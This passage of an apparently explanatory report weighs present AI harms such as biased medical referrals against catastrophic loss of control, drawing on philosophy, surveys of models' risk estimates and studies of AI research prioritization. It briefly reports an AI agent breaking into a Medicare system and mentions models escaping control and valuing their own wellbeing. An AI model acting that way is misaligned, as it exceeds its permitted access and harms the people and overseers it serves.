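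The reply also doesn't answer the argument from injustice. When an algorithm passes someone over because of race, that person is wronged as well as made worse off, and other people gain from it. Even if an extinction event harmed everyone equally, this person would still have a claim. Someone who thinks a society must first stop wronging its own members won't change their mind because a different danger threatens everyone.

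In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?", Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that technical fixes alone can't make AI safe, because the harm depends on the institutions and people around a system. They also argued that a narrow group of engineers shouldn't define safety for everyone else. Someone who is very worried about extinction can accept both points. They don't settle which problems should come first, but they do imply that a wider group should decide.

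Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more hostile argument in 2024. As Silva and Oduro summarise it, much of the AI safety movement descends from overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, which inherited ideas about intelligence from the eugenics movement. On this account, followers of these ideologies hope for a technological paradise, fear an apocalypse, and treat harm to particular groups as minor by comparison.

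This history could explain why some people find extinction scenarios compelling, and it is a reason to check their assumptions about whose lives have value. But it can't show that the scenarios are unlikely, since an idea with bad origins may still be true. Many people also fear AI catastrophe without holding any of these ideologies. Shulman and Thornley's calculation, for instance, relies only on people's ordinary wish not to die.

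Silva and Oduro also claim that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he represented all of humanity. On this view, a threat to him looks like a threat to humanity, while harm confined to Black people looks like a problem for a subgroup. In support, they cite their finding that none of the 2,182 safety papers they studied names Black communities in its abstract.

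A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that people draw the line according to how a harm happens. California's SB 53 requires a single incident and one of three kinds of conduct by a model. A lending algorithm that wrongly refused thousands of wealthy white applicants would fall outside the law, just as the referral algorithm does. But a neutrally worded law can still have unequal effects. If Black people suffer more of their harm from AI through many small decisions, a law that covers only sudden incidents protects them less. Silva and Oduro's stronger evidence is the harm that safety measures such as toxicity filters do to Black speakers, which researchers still classified as an ethics issue.

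### How much caution is right when a probability is tiny or unknown?

When we calculate expected harm, a 0.1% chance of 8 billion deaths counts the same as 8 million certain deaths. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability. One way to do this is to square the chance of avoiding the worst outcome. A 99.9% chance of avoiding extinction becomes about 99.8%, so extinction gets a weight of nearly 0.2%, about double its probability. Loss of control rises to about 16 million and the attack to about 40,000, while biased decisions stay at 5,000 because they are certain.

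The same attitude can reverse the ranking if a funder applies it to the difference their own money makes. Suppose again that $10 million can either fund audits that are certain to prevent harm equal to 500 deaths or buy a 1 in 16 million chance of saving everyone. The worst outcome for this funder is a grant that achieves nothing. This funder squares the 1 in 16 million chance of doing better, so the second grant counts as saving only about 0.00003 lives.

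A risk-averse funder who worries about how the world turns out therefore prefers the work on loss of control by about two to one, while one who worries about wasting the grant prefers the audits by 16 million to one. The first attitude seems more appropriate for someone who wants to protect people, because it makes no difference to them whether this grant or something else saved them. The second is easier to understand in an official who has to show taxpayers what their money achieved. Buchak has also argued that risk aversion can be a good reason to split donations between charities.

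In "Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?" (2024), Richard Pettigrew argues that someone who counts all future lives may have to prefer extinction if they are sufficiently risk-averse. A long future might contain vast amounts of happiness or misery, and for such a person the miserable future is the worst outcome and extinction only the second worst. Hardly anybody will accept this conclusion, which gives longtermists a reason to give up either risk aversion or their way of adding up future lives. The argument doesn't apply to a funder who counts only people alive today and for whom extinction is still the worst outcome.

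Another kind of caution applies when nobody knows the probabilities. Bostrom compares this situation to a cave that may contain a hungry lion, which is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether it is empty. Bostrom also points out that an analysis that finds a tiny risk may be flawed. If an analysis estimates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a flaw hiding a true risk of 1%, the possible flaw adds about 1 in 10,000 to the risk, a hundred times the original estimate.

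The possibility of a flaw is a sound reason to distrust very small estimates of risk, but an estimate that a safety project will lower the risk can also be flawed. The project might do nothing or make matters worse. Bostrom rejects the extreme form of caution, which is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Humanity can never rule out extinction, so anyone following that rule would have to plan as if extinction were coming, and might as well enjoy the time left.

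### Does a developer owe more to the people its systems harm now?

The discussion so far fits a donor who has harmed nobody, but a company that sold a biased referral algorithm is in a different position. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished the duty to make up for one's own wrongs from the general duty to do good. If you break a neighbour's window, you owe the neighbour a new one, even if a hospital could make better use of the money.

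This duty works like a debt, which the company pays before deciding how to use the rest of its money. If finding and compensating the affected patients costs $200 million, the company owes that amount whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or zero. If we instead treated the duty as a weight, it would have to multiply the harm from biased decisions by more than 1,600 to rank them first in the example.

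One reply is that duties give way when enough is at stake, an idea Heikkinen examines in Greaves and MacAskill's argument. Ross also allowed that a more pressing duty can override the duty to repair. If a company could afford either to compensate patients or to stop a model that was about to escape its control, but not both, it should stop the model. Real developers rarely face that choice. They usually choose between compensation and either a larger training run or profit.

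A company also owes its potential future victims more than charity. If its model might one day escape its control, the company is creating that danger, so its duty not to endanger people covers those it might harm next year. A driver who has injured a pedestrian has to pay for the injury and also stop speeding, and doing one doesn't excuse neglecting the other. The company can meet its duty to future victims partly by delaying a release, which doesn't reduce the patients' compensation.

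The Medicare breach is a small real example. OpenAI knew about it for weeks before telling the Australian agency. Because the known damage was slight, a prompt warning would rank near the bottom of any list ordered by expected deaths. OpenAI still owed the agency that warning because its own agent had broken in. An unconnected charity with the same budget would have had no such duty, so two prioritizers can agree on every fact and weight and still be right to act differently.

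### Can rights violations and deaths go on one scale?

Every calculation in the example converts a wrongly denied referral into a fraction of a death, and some philosophers doubt that a correct conversion rate exists. Joseph Raz gave a test for such cases in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose you can't say whether 200,000 discriminatory denials of care are worse than 2,000 deaths. If the two were equally bad, 2,001 deaths would be worse than the denials. If you still can't say which is worse after adding the death, the two were not equal, and neither was worse than the other. Raz called such options incommensurable.

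Robert Nozick raised a different difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he treats rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, not as a count of violations to minimize. On this view, a hospital may not discriminate against one patient to prevent two cases of discrimination elsewhere. Such actions are ruled out altogether, so they don't belong on a list of trade-offs. But a funder deciding how much to spend on stopping other people's violations still needs some way to compare them with deaths.

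Governments regularly make comparisons of this kind. US agencies estimate the value of a life partly from the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs, and the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. The method assumes that people know roughly what risks they are accepting. A patient who has never heard of the referral algorithm has had no chance to accept or refuse its bias, so we can't use people's behaviour in the same way to estimate the value of avoiding discrimination.

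Some comparisons are possible without an exact rate. Almost everyone would agree that one wrongly denied referral is less bad than a thousand deaths. A prioritizer can use a range, such as the earlier 1/200 to 1/20 of a death per denial. Loss of control at a probability of 0.1% ranks first throughout that range. If no fact or argument can narrow the range, the order of biased decisions and the attack is undetermined. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, loss of control comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and its order relative to biased decisions is undetermined too.

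## What happens when an AI system does the ranking?

An AI system that ranks the three invented problems also has to decide how many denied referrals equal a death, and it may return a list without stating that number. Some systems already make smaller decisions of this kind. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes one that decides which research directions should get an AI agent's limited compute. There seems to be no published study of an AI system ranking present harms against catastrophic risks, so the evidence comes from related tasks, such as stating probabilities, choosing between outcomes and judging research proposals.

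### What "rank by expected impact" leaves open

Suppose a foundation gives a chatbot the five-year forecasts from the invented example, including a million patients wrongly denied care, and asks it to "rank by expected impact". The instruction doesn't define "impact", so the system could interpret the word in any of these ways.

| What the system takes "impact" to mean | Biased decisions | Attack | Loss of control | Ranked first |
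|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, with a denial as 1/200 of a death | 5,000 | 20,000 | 8,000,000 | Loss of control, then the attack |
| Expected deaths, with a denial as 1/20 of a death | 50,000 | 20,000 | 8,000,000 | Loss of control, then biased decisions |
| Mean score on the capped five-level scale | 4.0 | 1.08 | 1.004 | Biased decisions |
| Deaths that $10 million would prevent | 500 | 200 | 80 | Biased decisions |

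The last row assumes that the money would remove 10% of the harm from biased decisions, 1% of the harm from the attack and 0.001% of the harm from loss of control. The foundation supplied none of those figures, so the system would have to make them up.

How the system interprets a ranking criterion probably depends first on its training text. A language model learns to continue what people have written, so it tends to use phrases as they did. People who write about "expected impact" often count every death equally. A request to rank by "urgency for affected communities" would draw on different writers and might well produce a different order.

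Developers then train the model to follow written principles, which can also change its weights. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, adjusted a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly built from US census profiles. This reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training examples. But Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, think ordinary alignment training mostly changes a model's style and leaves the values it absorbed from text largely intact. If they are right, a developer's published principles are a poor guide to how its model will rank harms.

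The user also adds weights through the wording of the request and any rating scale included in it. For example, a model that uses Saeri and colleagues' severity scale would also adopt the low value that scale places on a life.

Developers often train one model to produce outputs that a second model scores highly, so the second model's priorities can also affect a ranking. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored plans for alignment experiments, with instructions to draw on its "general research taste". That taste probably includes a view about which problems matter, and a model trained on the scores could learn this view without anyone having written it down.

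### One question, 241 models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for one of the inputs, the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Kauk used the version of Grace and colleagues' question without a deadline, gave the models no web access, and averaged five answers from each.

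| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave about 7% at the cheap end of the price range and 13% at the expensive end. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than those from American developers. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its best guess, but raised the top of its plausible range.

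We shouldn't treat these answers as 241 independent opinions. The survey question and its published results may have been in the training data, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or the like. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by alignment training. Anyone who added them to the human surveys as new evidence would largely be counting the same opinions twice.

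Kauk also asked the models to choose the most likely primary cause from four options. Loss of control, labelled "rogue AI" in the question, received 88% of the answers, competitive pressure 10% and organisational failure 1%. The models almost never chose malicious use, although researchers in the UCL survey most often named it as their greatest worry. The two results are compatible, because malicious use could be the most likely way for AI to kill a million people without being the most likely way for it to kill everyone. The models were asked only about extinction or permanent disempowerment, so a funder who cut spending on misuse because of their answers would be ignoring all lesser catastrophes.

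### Why 10% is not yet a priority

The question has no deadline, so a system has to decide how the 10% risk is spread over time before using it in a ranking. If it spreads the risk evenly over a century, the chance in any five-year period is about 0.5%, or 40 million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills everyone. If it places nearly all of the risk after 2050, the chance over the next five years might be 0.01%, or 800,000 expected deaths. The first estimate is 50 times the second, while the top of the models' middle range is less than five times the bottom.

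The system also has to decide how bad disempowerment is, since people who permanently lose power over their future might still live long lives. Counting disempowerment as half as bad as extinction gives a lower total than counting the two equally, and no forecast can show which is right.

The ranking also depends on the scale. Even if the whole 10% fell within the next five years, the mean score for loss of control on the capped five-level scale would be 1.4, far below the 4.0 for biased decisions. Two systems that both state 10% could put loss of control at opposite ends of the list if they use different scales.

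### Exchange rates hidden in a model's choices

Researchers can also try to infer how much weight a model gives different outcomes from the choices it makes. Mazeika and colleagues drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between them by answering "A" or "B". The team asked every question in both orders, then gave each outcome a score so that the gap between two scores predicted how often the model preferred one outcome to the other. Larger models chose more consistently, and their scores were more alike.

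For things that come in quantities, such as lives saved, the team fitted a curve:

score = *a* × ln(number) + *b*

The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of the quantities that get the same score. GPT-4o's scores equated roughly ten American lives with one Japanese life and put the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The shape of the curve matters as much as these rates. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 million deaths to 8 billion adds only as much to the score as going from one death to 8,000. If we give one death a score of zero and apply the curve to the invented example, the certain 5,000 deaths score 8.5, while a 0.1% chance of 8 billion deaths scores about 0.02. A system that averaged such scores would put biased decisions first, for much the same reason as the five-level scale does. The curve comes from choices about smaller quantities, so we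 don't know whether models treat extinction this way.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the unequal values arose because the questions forced a choice. When they gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair of countries. When they removed the middle option, the unequal values came back.

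This is good evidence against the claim that the model holds a firm view about Japanese and American lives. But a ranking also forces a choice unless the user allows ties, so a preference that appears only when the model must choose could still decide which problem comes first.

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's values depend on what it is writing. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or as part of a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The overall order barely changed, with an average agreement between contexts of 0.96 on a measure where 1 means an identical order. Yet about 61% of the outcomes changed position between at least two contexts, and choices about human lives were among the least stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one person's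 death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for none of the regions in the news, Reddit and no-context versions.

The ratio between two outcomes' scores changed by a factor of about 2.5 across contexts for the median pair, and by more than five for a quarter of the pairs. If a model's rate for converting denied care into deaths varied as much, the order of two problems in the invented example could change. The attack causes four times as many expected deaths as biased decisions, so it would still rank higher after a 2.5-fold change, but a fivefold change could put biased decisions ahead. Loss of control would stay first in both cases.

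A model's choices may also be a poor guide to what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each model and topic predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for testing, but the paper also reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. Watching an agent divide a budget is therefore a better way to learn how it will allocate money than asking for its preferences.

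### How models judge safety research

In *TASTE*, the closest study to an AI ranking of safety projects, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

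Details that should not matter changed the models' judgments. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed, by up to 25 percentage points, the probability a model gave that one was better. Each proposal also responded to a question, such as why defences fail against new attacks, and the models gave too much weight to how well the proposal answered it, although their instructions advised against this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points for pairs that responded to the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

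Even a perfect result on this test would not show that a model can set priorities between harms. The researchers rated the quality of each proposal, with a 5 meaning that it was comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher. Excellent plans to audit hiring software and to detect deception could both score 5. A model trained to match these ten people would also learn any preference they have for certain problems, whether or not a funder shares it.

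Research on other tasks is mixed on how much wording matters. When Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters, the ratings changed with the number of points on the scale, the model's assigned role, and whether it had to give reasons first. But *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that AI reviewers of conference papers were largely insensitive to changes in their instructions. Those instructions included explicit criteria, which may have left less open to interpretation.

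One remedy is to word the request in several ways and average the results, as *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) does with five versions of each request. Averaging reduces the effect of any one phrasing. But if none of the versions gives a time horizon, the average will still depend on whatever horizon the model assumes.

AI agents have also chosen their own safety research, within limits set by people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems, including social bias and privacy violations as well as deception and power seeking. The agents ranked possible methods, tried the most promising and repeated the process. On all seven problems for which human researchers also submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although the humans could not revise theirs. The agents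 were therefore good at deciding how to reduce social bias, but the decision to include it among the ten problems was made by people.

### Better forecasts do not bring better weights

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap could easily be due to chance. The title of another recent report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, makes a similar claim about a different test.

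Forecasters can improve like this because they can check their predictions against events, but no event will settle whether a denied referral should count as 1/200 of a death or 1/20. A system could therefore match the best human forecasters and still use weights that its user would reject.

The Metaculus results don't validate the models' 10% estimate either, for the same reason that short-run accuracy settled little in the 2022 tournament. In Kauk's data, newer models' estimates were no higher or lower than older models' estimates, although forecasting bots improved greatly over part of the same period. The newer models' estimates were closer together, which could mean that these models assess the risk better or that they were trained on the same texts.

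If moral questions have correct answers, more capable systems might also get better at choosing weights, but we would have no way to measure whether they had. Less controversially, they can point out what a set of weights implies. For instance, a system could have warned Saeri and colleagues that their scale puts inconsistent prices on a life.

A system could also try to predict the weights that the person it works for would use. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) shows that current models have trouble with this. If a model judges that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also judge that the person would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers were not consistent enough in this way for any single set of values to reproduce them.

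### When many agents share one weighting

Human researchers spread their effort partly because they disagree. If 1,000 researchers each worked on the greatest worry they named in the UCL survey, about 45 would work on bias and 34 on existential risk. If 1,000 copies of one AI system each worked on the problem that system ranked first, they would all work on the same one. Any mistake in how the system weighed the problems would then affect all the work, and asking more copies would not reveal it.

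Switching to another company's system might not help much. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. Kauk found that the models' estimates of existential risk varied only a fifth as much as the researchers'.

Copies can also crowd into one field even when their weights are right. Suppose a field spends $10 million a year, each doubling of its spending achieves the same amount, and 100 agents each have $1 million to give. Each agent calculates what its own million would add to the original $10 million. If all of them choose this field, together they achieve only about a quarter of the sum of their separate estimates. A coordinator could avoid this by dividing the whole $100 million at once, which requires setting an amount for each problem instead of picking a single winner.

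A shared weighting also has an advantage, because an organisation can publish, criticise and correct it everywhere at once, which is impossible with the private opinions of 1,000 people. Chen and colleagues also found no link between how widely their agents explored and how well they scored. But those agents were working towards a fixed target, and variety in weights matters most when the target itself might be wrong.

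One line in the scoring rule can determine how much weight every agent gives each problem. For each problem, Chen and colleagues combined scores from several tests using a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one test shows no improvement. If a laboratory combined its scores for bias and deception in the same way, no agent could succeed by working on deception alone. With an ordinary average, an agent could ignore bias and still do well.

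### A test that readers can run

Anyone with access to a chatbot can check how much its ranking depends on the request. The test needs about ten problems, each described in a sentence of similar length. Three is too few, because the rank correlation between two orders of three items can take only four values.

1. Ask for a ranking ten times in separate conversations, shuffling the list each time. Split the answers into two halves and average the ranks in each. The difference between the halves shows how much the order varies by chance. (*PRISM* (2026), a test of AI peer reviewers, uses repeated runs in this way.)
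2. Change one thing at a time and ask ten times again. Reword the request without changing its meaning, then change the horizon from two years to 50, then replace the plain ranking with scores from 1 to 5.
3. Compare the average order under each version with the original order.

For the comparison, take the difference *d* between each problem's two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. With *n* problems and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

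1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation between two orders is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A spreadsheet can calculate it, even when there are ties.

Rewording the request should lower the correlation between rankings no more than chance does. If the drop is much larger, the ranking is too unstable to use. A longer time horizon may change the order for good reasons, and a system that gives the same list for two years and for 50 may be ignoring the horizon. If the order changes with the rating scale, the user has to decide which scale reflects what they care about.

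The correlation can stay high even when the top problem changes, which is the change that matters most to a funder. If the top problem out of ten falls to fifth place and the next four each move up one, the correlation is still 0.88. It is therefore worth recording how often each problem comes first.

Repeating the test with the probabilities, the numbers of people harmed and the effects of spending written into the request can separate the system's weights from its forecasts. The request can also call for the weight given to each kind of harm, whose lives count and the period covered, so that a reader can redo the calculation with other weights. If the order still changes between runs but the stated weights don't, the system has either made an arithmetic mistake or not used those weights.

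## Must there be one list, and how can it be made when values differ?

Two people who redo a ranking with their own weights can end up with different lists. The difference matters when they share a budget, as members of a grant committee or taxpayers under the same government do, but not when each spends their own money. How much they have to disagree about depends on whether work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk take resources from each other.

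### Does fear of extinction distract people?

Many critics of AI safety think that focusing on unlikely catastrophes postpones justice for people whom AI already harms, because talent, funding and attention are finite. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of this argument about public attention. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts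 would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
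|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.42 drop in May supports the distraction argument. That drop narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it, so it was probably noise. In June, participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

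The experiments are good evidence that scary headlines don't make people dismiss bias or misinformation, at least immediately after reading them. They are much weaker evidence about priorities, because someone can rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10. The first two experiments also included ranking questions, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that cites the result, notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

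An institution with 100 employees can't assign all of them to each of two problems, even if worry about both is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, dropped bias from its remit to concentrate on security, a change that a survey of newspaper readers would not have detected. But total resources can grow, as the simultaneous rise in ethics and safety papers suggests.

A grant for research on loss of control takes money from research on bias only if the donor would otherwise have funded research on bias. If the money would have gone to malaria research, work on bias loses nothing. A university with one job to fill does face a trade-off between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat the influence of funding sources on the divide as an open question.

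### Projects that help with both

Some projects reduce both kinds of harm. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) suggests four policy areas where this is likely: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, defences against disinformation, and limits on surveillance and hidden persuasion. People can support limits on surveillance because companies already exploit personal data, or because a future regime might use the same tools to impose its values permanently.

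Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found openings in technical research too. Their collection includes doubts from both fields about whether tests of AI systems measure what they are supposed to. According to one paper, a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only detect whether the sentence contains a negation. A better theory of testing would help people who audit hiring software as well as people who look for deception. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recommend studying how safeguards interfere with one another, such as how toxicity filters interfere with fairness. Another neglected subject is how AI systems built from the same components could fail together. Only six of the papers that engage with both fields discuss it.

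A joint project is usually less effective against each problem than a specialised one, so it may not be the best use of money. In the invented example, $10 million spent on audits prevents harm equal to 500 deaths. Suppose the same amount spent on preventing loss of control also prevents 500 expected deaths, and a joint project with the same budget is 60% as effective at each task. The joint project then prevents the equivalent of 300 deaths from each problem, or 600 in total.

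Someone who counts all these deaths equally should choose the joint project. Someone who gives deaths from biased decisions more than 1.5 times the weight of the other deaths should choose the audits, and someone who gives them less than two-thirds of the weight should choose the work on control. The joint project is the first choice for people between these limits and the second choice for everyone else, which makes it a natural compromise. A person who cares about only one of the problems gets 60% as much from the joint project as from their first choice, and would get nothing from the other side's first choice.

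### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas base their proposal on an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure without resolving their deeper disagreement. They recommend it when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They note that such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

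They also draw on the history of other technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s, which reduced their field to a caricature. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s focused on concrete shared goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. A few cases can't show that unity caused the success, but policymakers probably find it easier to ignore experts who contradict one another.

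Stix and Maas warn that an agreement of this kind may collapse when AI changes, because nobody has established its limits. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And the two sides may agree only on words that commit nobody to anything, such as "developers should act responsibly", rather than on a concrete commitment such as a certification scheme with named tests.

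Incident reporting shows how hard it can be to turn agreement on wording into agreement on policy. Both camps could support a duty to report serious AI failures. But California's SB 53 defines those failures in a way that leaves out a health algorithm that refers too few Black patients. Before the two camps could agree on a reporting law, they would have to agree on which failures are serious, and that depends on the values they disagree about.

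Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose that both camps use ordinary risk management. They compare the dispute to a meeting at a chemicals company where one executive worries about spills and another worries that the business has no long-term future. Competent managers would work on both problems in proportion to each risk. They could also acknowledge a risk and decide to tolerate it for now, so recognising the danger of extinction wouldn't commit anyone to a particular policy.

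Their most useful suggestion is to evaluate a risk separately from the politics of talking about it. A critic may be right that talk of extinction helps large companies avoid regulation, but that doesn't make extinction less likely, and estimating its probability doesn't address the complaint about the companies.

Sætra and Danaher admit that some people would refuse to take part. Critics who think the other camp follows an ideology rooted in eugenics are unlikely to fill in a grid with its members. The grid is also a risk matrix, a tool that Cox showed can rank risks in the wrong order. And the phrase "in proportion to each risk" gives a manager no way to compare a denied referral with a death.

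### Reporting how far each rank can move

When projects don't overlap, somebody still has to choose between them. One method is sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the ranking with every plausible set of inputs and publishing the range of ranks for each problem. The table does this for two forecasts of loss of control and two weights for a wrongly denied referral, keeping the earlier figure of 20,000 expected deaths from the attack.

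| Chance of loss of control | Weight of one denial | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1/200 of a death | Loss of control | Attack | Biased decisions |
| 0.1% | 1/20 of a death | Loss of control | Biased decisions | Attack |
| 0.0001% | 1/200 of a death | Attack | Loss of control | Biased decisions |
| 0.0001% | 1/20 of a death | Biased decisions | Attack | Loss of control |

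When both the forecast and the values vary, each of the three problems can rank anywhere from first to third. That result is accurate, but it doesn't help a funder choose. Holding the forecast fixed and varying only the values is more helpful. A committee that accepts a forecast of 0.1% can then choose its top priority without discussing how much weight to give a denial, but one that accepts 0.0001% has to discuss it first.

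The share of cases in which a problem comes first depends on which cases the analyst included, so it does not measure how strong the argument for that problem is. Loss of control comes first in half the cases here, but in four out of six if we add the AI experts' median forecast of 0.02%.

Ranks also don't show how far apart problems are. In the table's first row, loss of control causes 400 times as many expected deaths as the attack, while in the third row the attack causes only 2.5 times as many as loss of control, but both gaps count as one rank. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security compared cross-border threats as different as terrorism and invasive species, and looked for agreement on the ones that stood out. Often the numbers justify no more than sorting problems into a few groups in this way.

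### A separate list for each set of values

A prioritizer can also publish several lists and say which values produce each one. The next table uses the 0.1% forecast, counts a denial as 1/200 of a death, and applies four of the moral positions from earlier in this report.

| Value position | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death of every living person counts equally | Loss of control | Attack | Biased decisions |
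| Future generations count too | Loss of control | Attack | Biased decisions |
| The person with the most at stake comes first | Biased decisions | Loss of control | Attack |
| A developer first repairs the harm it caused | Biased decisions | Loss of control | Attack |

The first two lists are identical. Under this forecast, people who argue bitterly about future generations could accept the same list, though it would be hard to tell that from their arguments.

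The third list assumes that the funder can solve a whole problem and that someone can identify in advance the patients who will be denied care. An attack that could happen anywhere in the world gives each person only a 0.00025% risk of death, far below the 0.5% for those patients and the 0.1% for anyone facing loss of control. But if everyone knew the target was one city of a million people, each resident would face a 2% risk, and the attack would move from last place to first.

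Separate lists suit an adviser who serves many funders, because each funder can pick the list that matches its values. They are less useful to a government, which still has to act on one of them. People can also dispute which positions should get a list. Two of the four lists put biased decisions first, which looks like a tie, but an editor could easily break it by adding another version of either view. A reader who treats the lists as votes would then be misled.

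### Dividing the money instead of ranking

A budget has to set an amount for each problem but doesn't have to rank them, and there are two good reasons to fund more than one.

One reason to split a budget is diminishing returns, which can justify a split even when everybody shares the same values. Suppose each $10 million spent on audits removes 10% of the remaining harm from biased decisions, so that the first grant prevents harm equal to 500 deaths, the second 450, the third 405 and the fourth about 365. Every $10 million spent on loss of control prevents 400 expected deaths, and every $10 million spent on the attack prevents 200. A funder with $100 million who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible should spend $30 million on audits, $70 million on loss of control, and nothing on the attack.

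The shares of funding depend on the weights as much as the ranking does. If the funder counts deaths from biased decisions twice as heavily, the audits should get $90 million, and if it counts them half as heavily, they should get nothing. The split is so sensitive because the returns on work to prevent loss of control stay constant. If those returns also fell, the split would change less.

The other reason is moral uncertainty, or being unsure which moral view is right. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be correct. The delegates then bargain over what to do. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities turned this idea into an online tool. Users choose how many delegates each moral view gets and which rule the parliament uses to divide a budget among charitable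 projects.

The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose 60 delegates who care only about loss of control and 40 who care only about biased decisions have $100 million to allocate.

- If the largest group decides, loss of control gets everything.
- If each group controls a share that matches its size, loss of control gets $60 million and biased decisions get $40 million.
- If the groups bargain, they may put the whole $100 million into the joint project that is 60% as effective at each task. Each group then gets as much as it would from $60 million of specialised work.

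Compared with the proportional split, bargaining leaves the larger group no worse off and gives the smaller one 50% more. This works only if a good joint project exists and can absorb the money without becoming less effective.

A parliament doesn't remove the need for weights, because the number of delegates each view gets is a weight. If every view gets the same number, someone can double a view's influence by describing it as two slightly different views. Still, a funder torn between two positions may find it easier to split the delegates 60 to 40 than to say how many denied referrals equal a death.

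### How the EPA ranked 31 unlike risks

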